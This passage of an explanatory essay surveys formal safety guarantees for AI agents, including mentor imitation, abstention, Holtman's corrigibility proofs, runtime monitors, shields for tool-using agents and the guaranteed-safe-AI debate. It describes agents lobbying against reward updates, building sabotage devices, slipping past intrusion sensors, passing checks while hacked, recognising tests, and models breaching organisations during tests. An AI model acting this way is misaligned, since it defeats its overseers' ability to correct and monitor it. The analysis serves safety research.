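A Bribal Cat would have trouble bribing this agent, because it imitates its mentor and doesn't use rewards. The Cat would have to bribe the mentor instead. Kosoy's agent and Mentee are easier to bribe because they choose actions based on expected reward.

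### Mentors who err or answer too late

Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, but then their agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as that mentor. If the mentor's actions carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe at each step, the mentor has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 steps. A multiplicative regret of 0.1 lowers this to 33 per cent for the agent. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that perhaps nobody should build such an application without one.

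Kosoy's agent is more sensitive to mistakes because it treats everything the advisor does as safe. Suppose the advisor once takes an action that permanently lowers the attainable reward. Every hypothesis that describes the world correctly gives this action a probability of zero, because it assumes a sane advisor, who would never take it. The agent therefore rules out the correct hypotheses at once and may repeat the mistake elsewhere.

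Experiments in *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) show that the usefulness of an expert's data depends on the kind of errors the expert makes. The learners used Thompson sampling and also saw data from an expert. When the expert's errors were random, the data gave no improvement in the worst case. When the expert mostly demonstrated what would be best in a different world, the learners came to believe they were in that world and did worse than learners without an expert.

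Help can also come too late. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) considers irreversible acts, such as a transaction that nobody can reverse, that take no time and occur at a rate $\Lambda$ that monitoring doesn't affect. The probability of at least one in a period of length $T$ is

$$1-e^{-\Lambda T},$$

however many monitors are watching and whatever they may do afterwards. A compulsory delay before the act takes effect does help, because it gives someone time to stop it. The agents of Kosoy and of Plaut and colleagues avoid the problem by asking before they act, though only when they notice that they need to.

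Late feedback is much less harmful if the aim is only to keep losses low on average. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) studies a controller that adjusts itself based on the losses it observes. If each loss becomes known at most $D$ steps late, the bound on the average loss after $t$ steps rises by $D/(t+1)$. With a delay of 100 steps, the increase is about 0.01 after 10,000 steps. But a single catastrophe with a loss of 1 would add only 0.0001 to that average, so such a bound does little to rule out irreparable mistakes.

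### An agent that declines to act

A mentor may not be available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025; AISTATS 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains or follows an existing policy. If it abstains, it receives a reward of 0 and learns nothing. If it follows the policy, the reward is at most 1 and can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well for familiar inputs, and its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar.

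An agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Liaw and Plaut's agent therefore acts only within a trusted region around the familiar inputs, and stops acting in any part of that region where the evidence shows that acting does harm. The region is larger for longer time horizons. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret tends to zero, though the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions.

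Caution is not enough if every input is very unfamiliar, because using the policy might then bring either high reward or disaster, as in Heaven or Hell. The design also needs an option that is always safe. A medical program can usually decline to give a diagnosis, but a car in the middle lane of a busy highway can't safely stop driving.

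## How the assumptions are checked, and what the proofs are worth

Anyone who wants to rely on one of these theorems still has to find out whether the environment where the agent will run meets the theorem's conditions. No proof can settle this, because a proof is about a mathematical model. People can only gather evidence by simulating the agent, monitoring it or testing it many times, and each method misses some of the ways a condition can fail.

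### A simulator beside the proof

Holtman developed the car-factory simulator, the model and the proof together and used each to correct the others. Holtman found the correction $f_c$ by comparing several candidates in the simulator. The problem of self-sabotage emerged during work on the proof, and Holtman then used the simulator to confirm that the agent would build the sabotage device.

Simulating a perfectly informed agent is fairly easy, because the program can predict the future by running a copy of the toy universe's physics. All the simulations in the paper take less than two seconds on one processor core. The main difficulty was inventing enough tests to trust the code. In a few runs of the first version, rounding errors delayed the button press by one step. Holtman would like somebody else to rewrite the simulator from scratch, since agreement between two independent programs would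 be better evidence than one program's output.

A simulation can also show that a proven property is weaker than it sounds. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) replaces the stop button with an input terminal through which people can give the agent a new reward function at any time. A correction like $f_c$ compensates the agent for each change, and the agent never lobbied in the original factory.

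Holtman then let the people attack the factory and disable the petrol line if the agent kept building petrol cars for three steps after the update. The real agent obeys the terminal, so the attack never happens, but the agent calculates its compensation from an imagined future in which it ignores the terminal and the factory is attacked. A later update postpones the imagined attack and so raises the agent's total reward. At lobbying powers from 0.4 to 0.8, the agent lobbied for a later update, although it satisfied the theorem. At 1 or more it did not lobby, presumably because the imagined agent could then delay the attack by itself.

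However, no simulation can show whether the real world satisfies C1, the reward-preservation constraint. Holtman wrote every universe in the simulator, so they contain only what Holtman thought to include, such as a weasel.

### From the model to a machine

According to Holtman's 2020 paper, engineers can narrow the gap between a model and a machine by changing either one to be more like the other.

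For the first, Holtman designs an agent that looks only a limited number of steps ahead and uses learned probabilities. This agent is provably indifferent, from the moment it is switched on, to who controls the future signals from the terminal. The proof needs its constraints to hold only in the agent's learned model, and Holtman builds them into that model. A guarantee that the agent will never break a vase could not hold from the start, because the agent would first have to learn what breaks vases. The indifference guarantee can hold from the start because it describes only how the agent chooses, but for the same reason it implies little about how those choices will affect the world.

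The proof covers every possible environment, so Holtman does not have to measure the agent's surroundings. But the modelled environment does not include the computer that runs the agent, so that computer cannot break in the model. To bring a real computer closer to this ideal, Holtman would put it in a separate building with five metres of mostly empty space around it, and use sensors to detect anything that enters. The agent loses reward if something does. Holtman also caps the reward for cars at twice the expected level, so that a moderate penalty can cancel anything the agent might gain by tampering. In the factory, where ten petrol cars earn 20 per step, a cap of 40 would limit total future reward to $40/(1-0.9)=400$. A penalty slightly above 400 would then be enough, far below the 10,000 that made the earlier agent easy to threaten.

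The penalty deters the agent only if the agent expects to incur it. Holtman imagines a robot covered in pink polka dots. The agent has no data on how the sensors react to such a robot, and it wrongly predicts that they have only a 0.027 per cent chance per step of detecting it. With a penalty of 400, the expected loss is about 0.1 per step, much less than the value of one car, so the agent may well send the robot in.

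Holtman considers this failure unlikely and thinks engineers could estimate its probability in simulations, since it involves large objects entering a room. It is harder to estimate the risk that the agent speeds up production in a way that makes the factory explode 20 minutes later. An agent that works directly with people is harder still to assess, because the people and the agent learn from each other.

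Holtman suggests testing the sensors during operation. Engineers build a decoy zone with the same sensors around a button that shuts the agent down, and the agent earns a high reward for pressing the button undetected. If the agent finds a way past the sensors, it should use that method on the decoy first. Few designs in this field check one of their own assumptions in this way, but the test covers only methods of intrusion that the agent discovers and that work on the decoy.

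Mathematics cannot determine whether five metres is enough. Bridge builders face a similar choice when they divide the strength of their steel by a safety factor such as 3. Part of that factor covers variation in the steel, which manufacturers measure well, and part covers oscillations that nobody can predict reliably. Holtman calls the shared rules for making such decisions "safety culture". These rules also reflect values, since car engineers accept more deaths per kilometre than aircraft engineers do. The rules change after disasters, which is a poor way to learn about agents whose first serious failure might be irreversible.

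### Watching the world while the agent runs

A machine can check during operation whether its surroundings still behave as the proof assumed. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive such checks from the verified model itself. The theorems they start from have the form

$$A\rightarrow[\alpha^*]\,S .$$

Here $\alpha$ describes one round of control decisions and physical motion, including the motion of the surroundings. The theorem is that if condition $A$ holds at the start, the safety property $S$ holds after any number of rounds. The monitor compares the state before and after each real round and checks whether the model allows that change. The proof still applies if it does; otherwise, the model doesn't match the real world, and the machine should switch to a fallback.

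The monitors can also check the decisions of an unverified controller, as *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains. This is useful for learned controllers, which are usually too complicated to verify directly.

In the RSS example, the gap is too short if the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. A monitor can detect within a fraction of a second that the front car is slowing too fast, but only after the assumption has failed. If the rear car can brake only at the 4 m/s² assumed in the proof, it may still crash. If it can brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency, it needs about 116 of the 147.75 metres available to stop. The monitor is therefore useful when the machine can do more than the proof assumes.

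Two later papers extend the method. In *VeriPhy* (2018), Bohrer, Tan and colleagues carry the proof through to the executable program, so safety depends only on whether the physical environment matches its model. They tested the result on commercially available robots. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) deals with machines that cannot observe their complete state.

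A monitor can record only what actually happens, while many of the assumptions in safety proofs concern what would have happened otherwise. For example, no monitor can determine whether one of the lamp robot's two switches was the dud all along or became the dud when the robot touched it. C1 is even harder to check because it also covers states that never occur. And in a world with traps, the first observation that contradicts the model may show that the agent is already in one.

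### What to verify before an irreversible act

One answer is to demand stronger evidence for actions that the agent can't undo. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a simulated rover that maintains a base on the Moon and gets its plans from a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model. The paper separates trusted knowledge, such as surveyed locations, from the inventory record, which may be entirely wrong. Each fact that matters is true, false or undecided, and only trusted initial knowledge or a physical measurement can decide it, not the inventory record or the planner's own claims.

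In one mission, a power unit has failed, and the spare part on record turns out to be unusable. The only working parts are in another unit that is still running, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The rover first tries to reset the failed unit, because a wrong guess there wastes only time. Before removing a part from the running unit, it asks Earth for permission and waits about five minutes for the answer.

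Huang and colleagues prove that the rover never takes an irreversible action on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes, as long as its measurements are sound. In 21,000 simulated trials with sound observations, the rover took no hazardous action, while a rover acting on unverified assumptions took one in 7 per cent of the trials. The extra caution added little time. The median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times when the rover verified the preconditions of every action. However, these trials assumed sound observations, so they tested the program and the proof but not whether the sensors of a real rover covered in Moon dust would be sound.

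*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) considers software agents that act on old records in their memory. For example, an agent's memory may list a folder as disposable when it has since become shared, or an email address as approved when an attacker planted it. The method keeps a set of possible worlds and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Otherwise the agent makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, that might rule out the worlds in which the action is dangerous.

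The set must contain the true world most of the time. Akewar and Ranjan set the threshold for keeping a world by using past cases in which the truth is known. If the true world is among the agent's candidates, this threshold discards it with probability at most $\alpha$. If it is missing from the candidates with probability $\beta$, then

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe action})\le \beta+(1-\beta)\alpha .$$

This quantifies the grain-of-truth assumption. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.1$, the bound is 14.5 per cent, and changing the threshold cannot bring it below 10 per cent. The main experiment used a small simulator, and the true world was always among the candidates. With $\alpha=0.05$, the agent acted unsafely in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 41.2 per cent for an agent that trusted the single most plausible world. Nobody knows what $\beta$ would be for an agent working in a real company.

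### A certificate that excludes worlds that recognise the agent

The broadest of these recent guarantees covers every controller that obeys a given filter. In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, Baheri and Wei (2026) study language models that act by calling software tools. Engineers define the state as the answers to a short list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent is inside a protected directory. The filter, called a shield, lists the calls permitted in each state. From logs of earlier runs, Baheri and Wei compute an upper bound on the probability of irreversible harm within $T$ steps. They assume the worst controller that the shield permits and the worst probabilities that the logs don't rule out.

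The certificate depends on four assumptions. The first three are that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, that harm is permanent, and that the agent can always halt safely. The fourth is that the environment responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it, which excludes environments that adapt to the agent's identity. This last assumption serves the same purpose as C3, the blind-physics constraint, and is often reasonable. For example, a file system deletes a file whichever program sends the command. The assumption is much less reasonable for a human colleague who knows which model made a request, or an attacker who looks for weaknesses in one particular model.

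Baheri and Wei also calculate how much the certified risk rises if the first assumption is slightly wrong. If the history can shift the probabilities of the next state by at most $\eta$ in total, the certified risk for a task of $T$ steps rises by at most $T\eta/2$. For 20 steps and $\eta=0.01$, that is 10 percentage points. Stating an assumption this way is better than a plain yes or no, because a user can see how much error the guarantee tolerates.

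The method needs a lot of data. For each state and action, the logs determine the true probabilities up to a total difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac2n\,\ln\frac{(2^k-2)R}{\delta}},$$

where $n$ is the number of logged uses, $k$ the number of possible results, $R$ the number of state-action pairs and $\delta$ the chance that the certificate is invalid. With $n=1{,}000$, $k=2$, $R=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 0.129, and the calculation may shift half of that to the harmful result. An action that did no harm in 1,000 logged uses still counts as having a risk of 6.4 per cent. With 100,000 uses, the figure is 0.64 per cent.

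Engineers also have to list the possible results of each call. Leaving out a possible result invalidates the guarantee, while including an impossible one only loosens the bound. In one experiment, the logs contained no example of one hazard. The shield still kept the system safe, while a method that relied on the observed frequencies certified the system as safe and then failed.

### Trials without a failure

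The simplest way to test a system is to run it many times and count the failures. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. When this chance is below 5 per cent, $p$ is implausibly high. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n ,$$

so $n$ runs without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about $3/n$. Two of the 2026 papers report series of runs without a hazardous outcome.

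| Runs without a hazardous outcome | System | 95 per cent bound on the rate | Failures this allows per million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Huang and colleagues, complete rover software | 5.0% | 50,000 |
| 1,050 | Baheri and Wei, seven controllers behind one shield | 0.29% | 2,800 |
| 21,000 | Huang and colleagues, simplified simulation | 0.014% | 140 |

The bound from the 1,050 runs applies to the mixture of the seven controllers. Each controller had 150 runs on average, which alone would give a bound of about 2 per cent. The main advantage of a proof over a test is that the certificate also covers an eighth controller added later, if the four assumptions hold, whereas the runs provide little evidence about it.

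The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that later use resembles them. It fails if the world changes, as when an agent handles a database safely 3,000 times and then meets a new version in which the same command deletes everything. It also fails if an intruder waits until the tests are over, like the hacked agent that passes Nayebi's check, or if the agent recognises when people are testing it.

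Testing also relies on the assumption that a failure in the test environment can't harm anyone outside it. In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

### Bugs in verified programs

Systems with machine-checked proofs can still fail in practice. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers work together. Code review and testing turned up 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers.

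The 16 bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. Faria (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quoted this result on a mailing list so that readers would not take the bugs as a failure of the proofs. *Study of correctness of verified systems*, MIT's lecture notes on the paper, explains that verified programs depend on an unverified operating system, for instance to send packets, and can make false assumptions about it. A specification can also be too weak, for example by allowing the system to carry out the same request twice.

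This is encouraging for proofs, since eight months of searching by hostile experts is a demanding test. But the assumptions covered only small interfaces to ordinary software, which the builders could inspect and test as often as they liked, and some were still wrong. The interface between an advanced agent and human society is far larger, so assumptions about it are probably harder to get right.

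### The 2021 dispute about Holtman's claims

In 2021, Holtman's summary of the corrigibility paper led to an argument on an AI safety research forum. Yudkowsky, who had not read the paper, wrote that the abstract made very large claims and that he would be very surprised if the paper fulfilled them. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, agreed after reading about six pages.

Turner and Holtman first disagreed about what the abstract claimed. It described a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents that works as intended "in a large set of non-hostile universes". Turner read this as a claim about how real agents would behave after deployment. He thought Holtman had proved a formal property that might match corrigible behaviour in some situations, and should have distinguished the property from the behaviour. Holtman broadly accepted this description of the result but thought the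 abstract had made the distinction clear. The paper defined six requirements, used "corrigible" as shorthand for them, and named a boundary condition in its abstract, as mathematical papers usually do. Holtman suspected that the critics expected mathematics to guarantee perfect safety in all circumstances, which nobody can achieve.

Holtman was right that every such proof has boundary conditions, and the abstract did say "non-hostile". But Turner had a point about how readers would understand it. C1 excludes any universe with even one conceivable state in which the agent can't protect its reward function. The set of remaining universes can be large and still not include ours, and few readers would guess from "non-hostile" that the condition is so strict.

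Turner and Holtman also had different ideas of corrigibility. For Turner, it meant a way of thinking in which an agent knows that its own motives may be flawed and therefore defers to people. Neither of them knew how to begin formalising that, and Holtman had formalised indifference to the button instead. No theorem could have settled this disagreement, because it was about what was worth proving.

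In his most specific objection, Turner asked how an agent that receives only a signal of 0 or 1 from the button can tell whether a human pressed it or a rock fell on it. Holtman answered that it doesn't have to, because any press should stop the agent, whatever caused it. Holtman did not trust any learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency and preferred to accept an occasional accidental stop.

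This is a good answer for a stop button, provided that stopping is safe. It is weaker for the input terminal in Holtman's 2020 paper, because a false signal there could give the agent a new goal. It also leaves part of Turner's worry unanswered, because the agent may care about the physical button even if it is indifferent to the signal. Holtman concedes in the 2020 paper that an agent could want to take the terminal apart for spare parts, and recommends separate measures against this.

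The last disagreement was about whether people can keep the world within the assumptions of a proof. Holtman argued that engineers can test an agent under certain conditions and then maintain those conditions. Turner replied that people might not survive the tests, and asked whether maintaining the conditions meant pausing the world forever. Holtman's example was an agent confined to a paperclip factory, with physical barriers, human overseers who have an off switch, and controls on what enters the building. These measures reduce the risk without eliminating it. Holtman advised against building agents that rebuild their entire reasoning system, barring a massive breakthrough.

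Engineers make dangerous machines acceptably safe this way, and the approach seems right for a factory. It offers much less for an agent with internet access, which is not confined and encounters new people and programs every day.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A more ambitious programme developed over the next few years. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should build powerful AI systems that provably satisfy requirements set by humans. They expected AI to make this feasible soon by helping with the proofs, and considered building such systems the only path to guaranteed control. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues divided the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof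 that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model corresponds to the environment class in the other theorems here.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody can model the world well enough. Some of the objection's premises are stronger than others.

It starts from the premise that proofs are about symbols and give no certainty about physical things. Everyone in the debate can accept this. Dalrymple and colleagues define their guarantee relative to a world model, and Holtman wrote in 2020 that a proof holds only inside a model.

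Dickson's central premise is that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model, such as human bodies and societies, and that nobody could measure their initial state precisely enough anyway. Defenders of the programme answer that a guarantee can cover a limited task and can use a cautious model, one that allows for more than can really happen, instead of an exact one. RSS's limits on braking and Baheri and Wei's sets of probabilities are cautious in this way. But the more a model allows for, the less the agent may do, and if the model allowed for every possible human reaction, the agent could do almost nothing. The answer therefore works for tasks whose dangerous outcomes people can list, such as deleting files, but nobody has shown that it works for an agent that gives advice to millions of people.

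Dickson also doubted that AI would improve matters in time. This premise is now partly out of date, because AI systems contribute to proofs, as GPT-6 Astra did when it improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound in 2026. But proving theorems faster doesn't make a world model true. If an AI system also writes the world model, somebody still has to check it against the world. If the model is too large for people to read, they would have to decide whether to trust it using the same tests and monitors as for any other claim.

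Dickson pointed out that a proof about a physical machine lacks the portability of a proof in pure mathematics, which anyone can check on a laptop. A buyer who receives a machine with a certificate still has to establish that it is the machine the certificate describes. Inspections and tamper-resistant hardware can help, but they require further assumptions about the inspectors and the hardware.

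The work from 2026 makes progress on a small scale, but none of it comes close to a guarantee for a generally capable agent. Baheri and Wei's certificate has all three parts of the programme: a finite model estimated from logs, a list of unsafe states, and a calculation that bounds the risk of reaching them. It treats the language model as a black box, so nobody has to understand how the model works internally. But it works only with a short list of facts chosen by engineers, a safe way to halt, and tasks of limited length. Huang and colleagues likewise depend on a list of irreversible actions that people wrote for one lunar base, and Akewar and Ranjan present their results as a proof of concept.

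A proof is most useful when its assumptions are easier to check than its conclusion, and these systems have that advantage over the corrigibility proof. An engineer can test in an afternoon whether a file system treats all callers alike, and can repeat the test after every update. But checking C1 would be harder than watching whether the agent lets people press the button.
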